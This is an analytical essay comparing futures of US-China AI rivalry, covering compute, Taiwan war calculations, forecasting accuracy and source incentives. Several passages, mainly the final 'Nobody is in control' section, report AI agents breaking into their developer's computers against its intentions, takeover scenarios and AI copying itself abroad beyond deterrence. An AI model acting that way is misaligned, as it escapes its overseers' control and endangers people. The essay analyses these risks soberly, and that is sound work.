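China has enough electricity for either route. CNAS (2025) notes that China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more power, and that it is adding energy sources ten times as fast as the United States. If Chinese chips needed four times as much electricity for the same work, matching a five-gigawatt American data centre would take 20 gigawatts, about as much capacity as China added every 17 days in 2024. The real figure would be more than 17 days, because much of that capacity is solar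 and wind, which on average generate well below their rated capacity.

Capital is harder to find. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. Four American companies began 2026 planning to spend a total of $650 billion, according to Brookings, and they have since raised that figure. The full-stack route therefore depends on American investment collapsing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in compute fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. These obstacles could slow construction for years, but they're unlikely to stop it.

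### 2028: cheap AI for everyone else

On the deployment route, the best Chinese model in December 2028 is about six months behind the best American one, and the United States still has about five times as much compute (*inference*). Chinese factories and army units use AI more widely. Chinese military hackers have gained access to more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries (*published*). Defenders would still have better models for finding flaws, so Anthropic goes too far in saying that democracies would have no security advantage over China in AI at that point.

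Many countries would be better off because they could run advanced AI themselves. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that the Chinese model Kimi K3 offers near-frontier performance in a form that users can download and adapt. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each, so about ten H200 chips could hold the model. A health ministry in Kenya could afford that, keep patients' records in the country and adapt the model to Swahili. Gardels's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who worries about this appeal because American companies mostly sell closed models that cost more and are harder to adapt.

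Cheap Chinese AI also gives customers a second supplier, which limits what either superpower can demand of them. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes middle powers that are trying to stay independent of both superpowers, and this would suit them. The benefit would last only while the American supplier stayed in the market.

Beijing is already organising these customers. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* reports that Zhipu is offering foreign governments their own AI systems, though OpenAI sells a competing service and so has an interest in making Zhipu look threatening. In this scenario, perhaps 60 countries have joined the organisation by 2028,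 and some of their police forces have added Chinese language models to their camera networks (*inference*).

AI safety gets less attention on this route. Anthropic expects close competition to push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly (*published*). As of 2025, none of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Asia Society found that Chinese experts were more receptive to cooperation against criminals and terrorists than to proposals about humans losing control of AI. An agreement on biological weapons is therefore more likely than one on loss of control.

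The full-stack route looks much the same in 2028, except that investors have lost patience with American AI companies. The companies stop adding compute, and Washington relaxes its export controls to help Nvidia sell its chips (*inference*).

### 2031: pressure on the neighbours

On the deployment route, Chinese models are still about six months behind in 2031, but several of China's neighbours run their ports, tax offices and factories on Chinese data centres. Beijing could ask Vietnam to drop its objections to Chinese drilling in disputed waters, or the Philippines to send American missile launchers home. If either refused, Chinese companies might stop maintaining the data centres (*inference*).

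China has tried this with trade. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence battery, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese shops of Lotte, which had provided the site. South Korea kept the battery but said in 2017 that it had no plans to add more, join an American missile-defence network or form a military alliance with Japan and the United States. Australia gave up less after China restricted imports of its barley, wine and coal in 2020 and the Chinese embassy circulated a list of 14 grievances. Australian exporters found other customers for many of their goods, the government didn't meet the demands, and China had lifted almost all the restrictions by the end of 2024. China is therefore more likely to get its neighbours to promise restraint than to change alliances.

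Taiwan would face greater danger. Suppose China has more AI-guided drones than in the democratic future, and its leaders see only a 40 per cent chance that Taiwan's friends will fight. They give a landing a 30 per cent chance of success if those friends fight and a 60 per cent chance if they don't. The overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. With the prize still worth 100 and the expected harm at 35, an attack is worth 48 − 35 = 13, compared with −15 in the democratic future.

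China's leaders might wait anyway, because they would expect their position to improve with time. If they value a peaceful settlement on their terms at 50 and a continued stand-off at zero, they will hold back as long as they think the chance of a settlement is above 26 per cent. A Chinese lead therefore makes a preventive war less likely and an opportunistic one more likely. The risk of war would rise if a Taiwanese election or a new American commitment persuaded Beijing that Taiwan would never accept its terms.

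Taiwan could change this calculation without a lead in AI. If sea mines and cheap drones cut the landing's overall chance of success from 48 to 35 per cent, an attack would be worth nothing.

On the full-stack route, American compute stays flat from 2028. If China's grows by 40 per cent a year, America has 5.3 times as much compute as China in 2028, 1.9 times as much in 2031 and the same amount by the end of 2033 (*model*). China would have to sustain that growth mostly with DUV machines and imported chips, since even in the optimistic forecasts its EUV machines are not in mass production by then.

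A country about to overtake the United States might also stop giving its models away. Asia Society thinks China's commitment to open weights may be less durable than Chinese laboratories believe, although the laboratories' leaders reported no government pressure to close their models. In this version, Beijing has told the laboratories by 2031 to keep their best models private, and foreign governments have to rent access (*inference*). Their citizens would also be more exposed to Chinese censorship, because users can't retrain a model they only rent, as they can an open one. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that would discuss the Tiananmen massacre.

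### 2036: a powerful China with limits

By 2036 on the deployment route, China is the main supplier of AI and robots to much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its models are still a few months behind, and no country has to rely on only Chinese or only American AI (*inference*). Governments that want to watch their citizens can buy a complete surveillance system cheaply, and dissidents in those countries are worse off than in the democratic future.

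On the full-stack route, if American compute starts growing again in 2034, by 20 per cent a year, while China's continues to grow by 40 per cent, China will have 1.6 times as much by the end of 2036. If the two countries' models were equal at the end of 2033, and research speed followed the square root of compute, as in Parrack's figures, China would be only about five months ahead by the end of 2036 (*model*). The United States has a similar lead today and can't dictate to China.

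Debt would limit what Beijing could spend. Chinese households, companies and governments already owe about three times the country's annual output, and cheap AI exports may need subsidies for years. The population has been shrinking since 2022, and Chinese officials expect more than 400 million people to be over 60 by about 2035. The working-age population has been falling for more than a decade, although the commentator on OpenAI's scenarios lists its growth among China's strengths. Robots could replace many of the missing workers, which gives China a strong reason to deploy them, but robots don't buy goods or pay into pension funds.

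Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that weak demand and party control will stop China from leading at all, since no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. The point about demand is good, because household spending makes up about 40 per cent of China's economy, compared with nearly 70 per cent of America's. The history is less convincing, because few British adults could vote in 1800 and imperial Germany led the world in chemicals.

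Nuclear weapons would protect the United States from a stronger China much as they protect China today. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have none and rely on Washington's willingness to take risks for them. If Japan and South Korea lost confidence in that willingness, they could build their own nuclear weapons, which would limit Beijing's power but create new dangers (*inference*).

### Would China use a lead to attack?

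Chinese leaders seem to care most about keeping the Communist Party in power. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of the threats that AI poses to China, which is reproduced in *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026). Chen begins with political rumours, "hostile forces" and threats to the party's ideology. He then turns to cybersecurity, warning that American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber endanger China's critical infrastructure. He also lists espionage and military struggle. The warning about Mythos is some of the best public evidence that a senior Chinese official has noticed the American lead, though Chen's agency benefits when people feel threatened.

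*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places China's AI policy in a long history of using science for development and state-building. On that reading, Beijing wants AI mainly to make China rich and well governed by its own standards. Those aims don't rule out force. China attacked Vietnam in 1979, its last major war, and a 2005 law requires the government to use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible. China has also built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal against its claims there.

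This record makes a war of conquest far from China's borders unlikely, whoever leads in AI. China already puts pressure on its neighbours, and would very likely continue if leading in AI made it stronger. Taiwan is the hardest case to judge, because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not describe an invasion as aggression.

### Missile gaps and open societies

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for them. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

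Vagle (2026), a law student at Stanford, argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* that slowing American AI development would not let China win the race, and that people who fear it would are misjudging Beijing's capabilities. The argument is well supported on chips. Huawei's planned chips fall further behind Nvidia's in 2027, by a factor of 17 in the Hudson Institute testimony and 26 in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Some people also gain from the fear, as some did from fear of a missile gap in 1960. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* blames the technology industry for promoting the idea of a race.

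The comparison works less well for models, robots and drones. American officials couldn't inspect Soviet missile factories, but anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. Those tests show a real American lead of four to nine months, which a long pause by the United States would erase. China's lead in robots and batteries is also real. Schiffer (2026) goes to the other extreme in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, arguing that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That may be true of cheap models for everyday work, but it is hard to reconcile with China's shortage of chips.

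Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, argues instead that nobody in the West has the authority to control AI systems that can escape their limits, while the Chinese Communist Party has that authority and will use it. His reasons are that in open societies scientists issue warnings but legislators are slow to understand them, the public suspects AI executives of wanting rules that shut out competitors, and President Trump dismisses the worries as a hoax.

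Gardels uses "rule" to mean govern, so the argument doesn't predict that China will have the best models. It is a serious criticism of the United States, where the federal government can't require a company to hold back a dangerous model. But a government with the power to control AI may still use that power badly. A model can repeat party doctrine perfectly and still break out of a test environment. Officials under one-party rule also have strong reasons to hide bad news. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus, and a Chinese laboratory that lost control of a model might keep quiet for fear of similar punishment. The party can also hurt its own country's companies. A regulatory crackdown that began in late 2020 wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology firms.

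### The weakest links

The full-stack route is weakest in requiring two developments that would each be surprising. China would have to mass-produce chips years before most forecasts expect it to have the lithography machines, and American companies would have to stop adding compute for five years.

The link between wide use and political power is weaker in the deployment route. Chinese factories could use AI well enough to make China much richer without giving Beijing control over its customers, especially if they have downloaded the models. The route also depends on the Chinese armed forces learning to use AI well, but they haven't fought a major war since 1979, and Xi has removed many of their senior commanders since 2023.

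Five signs would suggest that the world is moving towards a Chinese lead:

1. A Chinese chipmaker produces 7-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese DUV machines before 2031.
2. Huawei's output reaches about 7 per cent of American AI chip output by 2029, which would put it on course to draw level by 2036.
3. American spending on AI data centres falls for two years in a row.
4. Chinese laboratories stop releasing their best models openly while foreign governments still depend on them.
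5. Beijing threatens to withdraw AI services or data-centre maintenance from another country, and that country changes its foreign policy.

### The two futures side by side

The democratic column shows the version in which China holds back from attacking Taiwan in 2031.

| Topic | Date | Democracies lead | China leads by deployment | China leads in the full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 2028 | US 18 months ahead | US 6 months ahead | US 6 months ahead |
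| | 2031 | US 12 months ahead | US 6 months ahead | US lead shrinking |
| | 2036 | US 4 to 33 months ahead | US a few months ahead | China about 5 months ahead |
| Chips and factories | 2028 | US has 11 times China's compute | US has 5 times; China uses AI in more factories | US has 5.3 times, but stops adding more |
| | 2031 | US has 8 times; allied plants open late | China extends its lead in robots | US has 1.9 times |
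| | 2036 | US has 4 to 5 times | China is the main robot supplier to much of the world | China has 1.6 times |
| Military balance | 2028 | Little changed | Chinese hackers have access to more infrastructure | Little changed |
| | 2031 | Attack on Taiwan worth −15 to Beijing | Attack worth 13, but waiting may be worth more | Balance moving towards China |
| | 2036 | Taiwan still secure | China dominates nearby seas | China stronger, but nuclear weapons still limit it |
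| Other countries' choices | 2028 | Allies use American AI; Brazil and Indonesia use both | About 60 countries join China's AI organisation | Cheap Chinese AI spreads |
| | 2031 | Japan shares an AI defence network with the US | Neighbours face pressure through data centres | Governments rent closed Chinese models |
| | 2036 | Many take American medicines and Chinese robots | Most keep two suppliers | Many depend on China |
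| Civil liberties | 2028 | US limits domestic weapons and data purchases | Police abroad add Chinese language models to cameras | Similar |
| | 2031 | US protections depend on courts and Congress | More governments buy complete surveillance systems | Chinese censorship reaches foreign users |
| | 2036 | China still authoritarian; US safeguards could fail | Repression cheaper in many countries | Repression cheaper and harder to avoid |
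| AI safety | 2028 | Independent tests in the US and allied countries | Both sides rush releases | Both sides rush releases |
| | 2031 | US has given up part of its lead for safety work | Cooperation mainly against misuse | Chinese models harder for outsiders to test |
| | 2036 | A lead of about a year would leave time for safety | Little time for either side to slow down | Safety depends heavily on Beijing |

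## How far can the two futures be trusted, and what do they leave out?

The two futures are useful for testing plans, but they aren't evidence that either will happen. Both depend on political decisions, and forecasters have recently been better at predicting how fast AI would improve than what governments would do about it. The two futures also leave out cases where each side leads in different areas, many countries have frontier AI, or people lose control of it.

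### How scenario writers work

A forecaster estimates how likely an event is. A scenario writer describes several plausible futures so that planners can decide what they would do in each. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, from fp21, treats forecasting and scenario writing as separate methods. Scenario writers usually list the forces that could shape the future, pick two or three that are both important and uncertain, combine their possible outcomes, and write a story for each combination. Two forces with two outcomes each give four futures, and three give eight.

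The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, used this method in a 2023 report on computer chips. Magistad's *Scenarios for Future US-China Competition* describes how more than two dozen experts listed over 200 forces that might shape the decade to 2032. A smaller group of retired officers, economists, and China and chip specialists cut the list to 40 and then to two: whether the world economy would be open or split into blocs, and whether China or the United States and its partners would lead in technology.

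| | Rival blocs | Open world economy |
|---|---|---|
| **United States and partners lead** | Cold War 2.0: China threatens Taiwan but doesn't take it | Great-Power Happy Hour: China stumbles and Taiwan prospers |
| **China leads** | Downward Spiral: China seizes Taiwan and TSMC's workers scatter | China Dream: Taiwan agrees to join China |

The group thought it "all but certain" that the world would move towards blocs in the first few years. Four years into the decade, that looks mostly right, but the other assumptions have a mixed record.

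| Assumption | Where it appears | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade splits into blocs | Both worlds on the left | Both sides have restricted key supplies, but Trump and Xi met three times this year |
| TSMC spreads its factories | Cold War 2.0 | Arizona is producing chips, but most advanced capacity is still in Taiwan |
| China makes its own leading-edge chips | Both worlds led by China | It still can't |
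| China uses its grip on critical minerals as leverage | Both worlds led by China | It did so in 2025, while the United States led in chips |
| American democracy weakens | Downward Spiral | It weakened sharply in 2025, while the United States led in chips |

The last two rows show a weakness of the method. The group placed mineral pressure and American democratic decline in worlds where China leads, but both happened while America was ahead. The two ten-year futures could be wrong in the same way. For example, the table comparing them puts American limits on domestic surveillance in the democratic column, but an American lead in AI wouldn't cause Congress to pass them.

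The Hoover group also missed some important forces. It met in 2022, and Magistad's chapter mentions AI only in an endnote about demand for chips. Magistad ranks 16 of the forces, with a change of leadership in China last, but doesn't include a change of leadership in Washington, although American policy on chip sales, tariffs and alliances has since changed a great deal with the president.

The exercise was still worthwhile because it was meant to find policies that make sense in several futures. Scenario planners call these policies robust, and call a policy contingent if it helps in some futures and does harm in others. The Hoover group recommended selling Taiwan "a large number of small things" to deter an invasion. Sea mines and cheap drones would help Taiwan in both of the ten-year futures, so that advice is robust. An American shield against all Chinese missiles is contingent at best,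 because it could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

### Why a vivid story isn't evidence

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, which can't be right, because a suspension after an invasion is only one of the ways relations could be suspended.

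The Taiwan crisis in the democratic future has the same appeal. Taiwan joins an AI defence network, China inspects ships, and American warships escort them. If, for illustration, the first step has a 30 per cent chance, the second a 40 per cent chance if the first happens, and the third a 70 per cent chance if the second happens, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 8 per cent. Specifying the year would lower it further. Some serious crisis over Taiwan by 2036 is much more likely than this particular one. The story is useful because it shows how China's view of its own future could change its decision, which would matter in other crises too.

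People who write a detailed scenario may not think it the most likely outcome. *AI 2027* is set in the year that its authors considered the single most likely for AGI when they published it, but they thought AGI would more likely than not come later. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that AI would develop more slowly.

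### What foreign policy experts expect

Surveys can at least show whether experts agree. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations asked its members, and members of partner institutions abroad, about the world in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section.

Forty-six per cent of the experts expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI, and 54 per cent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. They answered on a scale from zero to 100, and only 10 per cent chose a number between 40 and 60, so the average answer would describe a future that few of them expected.

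Some of the split may come from how respondents read the word "actors". If it means countries, today's frontier is close to the concentrated end, with the United States ahead and China behind it. If it means companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already three actors, without counting any Chinese laboratory. Brandt and Segal acknowledge that respondents may have understood the spread of frontier AI differently.

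The experts agreed much more about governance. More than 80 per cent put the coherence of AI rules in 2035 below 50 out of 100, and the median was 29. Over 70 per cent thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The survey closed in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Since then Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but Trump has warned against regulation. This mixed response fits the experts' pessimism better than their expectation that an accident would make governance more coherent, though the attack was less serious than the accidents many of them probably had in mind.

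The sample is far from representative. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent lived in North America and only 3 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific. Forty-one per cent were 65 or older, and 1 per cent were under 35. Sixty-one per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 per cent of those 65 or older. If these three groups had been the same size, about 49 per cent would have expected concentration. The small majority who expected wide spread therefore depends on how many older people answered. Seventy-three per cent of respondents knew international relations well, but only 39 per cent knew AI well.

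The survey didn't settle which country would lead, but a majority of these experts expected a world unlike either ten-year future. In both futures, the United States and China remain the only countries that matter at the frontier.

### How well do experts predict politics?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, but their predictions were barely better than giving each of three possible outcomes the same chance. The experts beat a group of undergraduates, but knowing a subject well increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

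A later study covers periods closer to a decade. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with.

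The spread of frontier AI is somewhat like the spread of nuclear weapons, because both depend on factories and materials that specialists can track. Taiwan's future is more like a question of whether a border will change. If the comparison holds, chip experts' views on when China will have advanced lithography machines deserve more weight than China experts' views on whether Beijing will attack by 2036.

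Even the nuclear result is fragile. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI changes quickly.

Many long-range forecasts are impossible to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that forecasters often word their predictions too vaguely, or predict things that nobody reliably measures by the time the date arrives. The statement that China "dominates nearby seas" in 2036 is too vague to grade. A prediction about the gap between American and Chinese models on a popular index could also become impossible to grade if the index is rescaled before then.

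### How recent AI forecasts have done

AI forecasters have a better record over short periods. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions for the following year and then grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A success rate of 48 per cent is respectable for bold predictions, but these looked only one year ahead.

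*AI 2027* is a better comparison for the two futures because it also combines technology with politics. The AI Futures Project wrote it and has graded it several times. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and later raised this to 75 per cent. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent.

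| Subject | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
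| Beijing brings its AI projects together and rushes to get compute | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The largest qualitative mistake was about Chinese politics. In the scenario, Beijing "wakes up" to AGI by mid-2026 and combines its laboratories' efforts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls that part "more of a miss" and says its writers aren't China experts.

Two reviews of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, each found at least one prediction that was off. A tally posted in a discussion of *How did Leo do* rates his predictions about AI's abilities, the growth of computing and investment as on track. It marks his prediction that open models would fade as wrong, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the frontier. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* says AI companies' revenue was well behind his forecast. It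 leaves open whether the American government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, as he predicted.

This is a small record, and *AI 2027* was graded by the people who wrote it. Still, both forecasts were more accurate about the technology than about China. The compute calculations in the ten-year futures therefore deserve more trust than the predicted political decisions.

The dates deserve little trust. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (Irish Examiner) reports that in January 2026 the *AI 2027* group expected AI to write code autonomously only in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

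In November they changed their minds again after METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's contribution to that speed-up was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

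If the forecasts are right, both ten-year futures go wrong almost immediately, because they assume that people will still be directing AI research in 2031. But the forecasts moved by several years within ten months, and they could easily move back.

### Who gains from which story?

Most people who describe these futures gain if others believe them. Anthropic recommends that Washington tighten chip controls and punish distillation, which would leave the company facing less competition from cheap Chinese models. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and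 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, which would also let Nvidia sell more chips. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to lead, but they recommend opposite policies, and each company's policy suits its own business. At least one of them must be wrong about which policy would work better, but we can't tell which from their business interests.

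Defence companies benefit when governments believe that AI will decide wars. The software company Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive, Alex Karp, was warning that China and Russia would own AI if America didn't. In August 2026 its shares rose 13 per cent in a day because of strong American demand for AI, according to *Palantir shares jump 13% as U.S. AI demand sends revenue soaring* (Fore, 2026). Investors can gain too. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

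Critics of the race have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation that reviewed long-range forecasts. The foundation has also funded RAND and CSET, whose researchers have written some of the most careful work on both sides of the question. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Almost everyone who knows a lot about AI policy has some connection to someone with a stake in it.

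A company's interest in a conclusion doesn't make its argument wrong, but it does make the company's support weaker evidence. Suppose a company would call for tighter export controls 90 per cent of the time if they worked and 70 per cent of the time if they didn't. Hearing that call should raise a person's confidence that the controls work from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. An admission that hurts the company is much better evidence. If the company would make it 50 per cent of the time when it was true and 5 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise a person's confidence that it is true from 50 to 91 per cent.

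OpenAI's report that its own agents had broken into its research computers is an admission of this kind. So is Anthropic's concession that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster. The claim that an American lead deters aggression benefits the companies that make it, so it needs support from people who don't sell AI. Evidence from the Federal Reserve supports the lead in compute, and evidence from two government testing centres supports the lead in hacking, but no comparable source has measured deterrence.

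### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, describes a wider set of futures. It is by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks, poor at others and eventually up against a limit. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

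| World | AI progress | Copying | China | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race, perhaps with an American crash programme |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | America stands alone and can afford to slow down |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Dangerous AI spreads widely, so defences matter most |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | America leads alone, but only briefly |
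| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long contest in research and industry |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G, and open models dominate |

The democratic future is closest to World Five, since China is trying to catch up and finds it hard. China's deployment route falls between Worlds Seven and Eight, because Chinese companies copy American models and concentrate on using and exporting them. The full-stack route begins in World Five but ends with China ahead. Sullivan and Feldman designed the eight worlds to guide American policy. None of the worlds starts from a Chinese lead, although Sullivan and Feldman say Washington should prepare for China to reach superintelligence first.

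Both ten-year futures therefore leave out the first four worlds. This omission matters because, according to CFR, leaders of the frontier laboratories who expect larger models to keep improving think superintelligence could arrive in three to five years.

The eight worlds aren't equally likely, and the answers that define them affect one another. Export controls make copying harder. China might start racing immediately if America reached superintelligence, so World Two could quickly become World One. Sullivan and Feldman recommend starting with the most likely world, testing each policy against the most dangerous ones, and watching for signs that the starting point was wrong.

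### Each side leads in different things

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs), Colin Kahl expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". The United States would keep its lead in the most advanced models and AI services, while China would spread slightly weaker, cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five AI races, including races to build AI into the economy and the armed forces, so a country could win one and lose another.

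Writing in January, after Trump had agreed to sell H200 chips to China, Kahl thought the sales made this outcome more likely. The sales have since stopped, but the division of strengths remains. China's deployment route is similar, except that the result counts as a Chinese lead, which fits 2026 less well than Kahl's description.

This world doesn't fit neatly into the eight, because a single answer about copying hides differences between technologies. Models are fairly easy to copy and chips are very hard to copy, and America would find it hard to catch up in batteries and magnets.

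If each side is stronger in different areas, that could help keep the peace, as in the 2025 trade truce, because each could hurt the other. But it could also make both overconfident. Suppose Chinese leaders look at their drones and give a landing on Taiwan a 50 per cent chance of success, while American leaders look at their software and give it 20 per cent. Using the numbers from the peaceful version of the 2031 crisis, an attack would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 to Beijing, compared with 7 for waiting, so it would attack. If Beijing shared Washington's estimate, an attack would be worth −20. An American lead in models wouldn't deter a government that thought the war would depend on something else.

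### Many countries have frontier AI

Being ahead of China would matter less in the world that 54 per cent of the CFR respondents expected, because dozens of states and other groups could do serious damage. A RAND report also treats how centralised AGI development will be as a basic uncertainty, and uses it to sort eight more futures.

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a story of this kind. A fictional American company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, with safeguards meant to survive retraining. By December 2027 outsiders have removed the safeguards. Criminals then automate attacks on shops, transport firms and town halls, and in 2028 the United States, the European Union and China hastily ban the open release of large models. The story also assumes that AI progress levels off by late 2026, which didn't happen. Faster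 progress would make the released models more dangerous.

The number of relationships between AI powers also grows quickly. Two powers form one pair, and 12 form 66. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident would be about 48 per cent with 12 powers. Real risks would vary between pairs, since Brazil and Japan, for example, have little reason to attack each other. But a government would still have many more capabilities and intentions to track.

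With dozens of possible attackers, threats of punishment would become less useful, but better defences would work against all of them. Smaller countries would also be harder to coerce.

### Nobody is in control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them, in ways those people can't correct. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In July, OpenAI's agents acted against the company's intentions, but the company could still stop them.

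Paul Christiano, who helped develop the usual method of training AI from human feedback, said in November that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called for a pause until safety and security were much better. Many other experts doubt this timetable, and the tests in which AI agents failed to do original research by themselves support a longer one. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms-control agreement.

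Deterrence offers little protection against such a system. A threat of retaliation works on a government because it has cities, an economy and its own survival to protect. An AI that had copied itself onto computers in many countries might have none of these. Threatening the country that built it would be useless if that country had lost control of it.

Who leads matters less as the risk of losing control of AI grows. Suppose that, if AI stays under control, a democratic lead is worth 100 points and a Chinese lead 40, and that losing control is worth 0. If the risk of losing control is 5 per cent whoever leads, a democratic lead is worth 57 points more than a Chinese one. If the risk is 50 per cent, the difference falls to 30 points.

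A country could then do better by accepting a smaller chance of leading. In the table, democracies have a 90 per cent chance of leading if they race and a 60 per cent chance if they go more slowly.

| Invented case | Risk of losing control if they race | Risk if they go more slowly | Value of racing | Value of going more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed adds little danger | 10% | 5% | 85 | 72 |
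| Speed adds a lot of danger | 50% | 20% | 47 | 61 |

If the slower pace carries a 20 per cent risk, racing is better only if its risk is below about 35 per cent. People who agree that a Chinese lead would be much worse can therefore still disagree about racing, depending on how much danger they think the extra speed adds.

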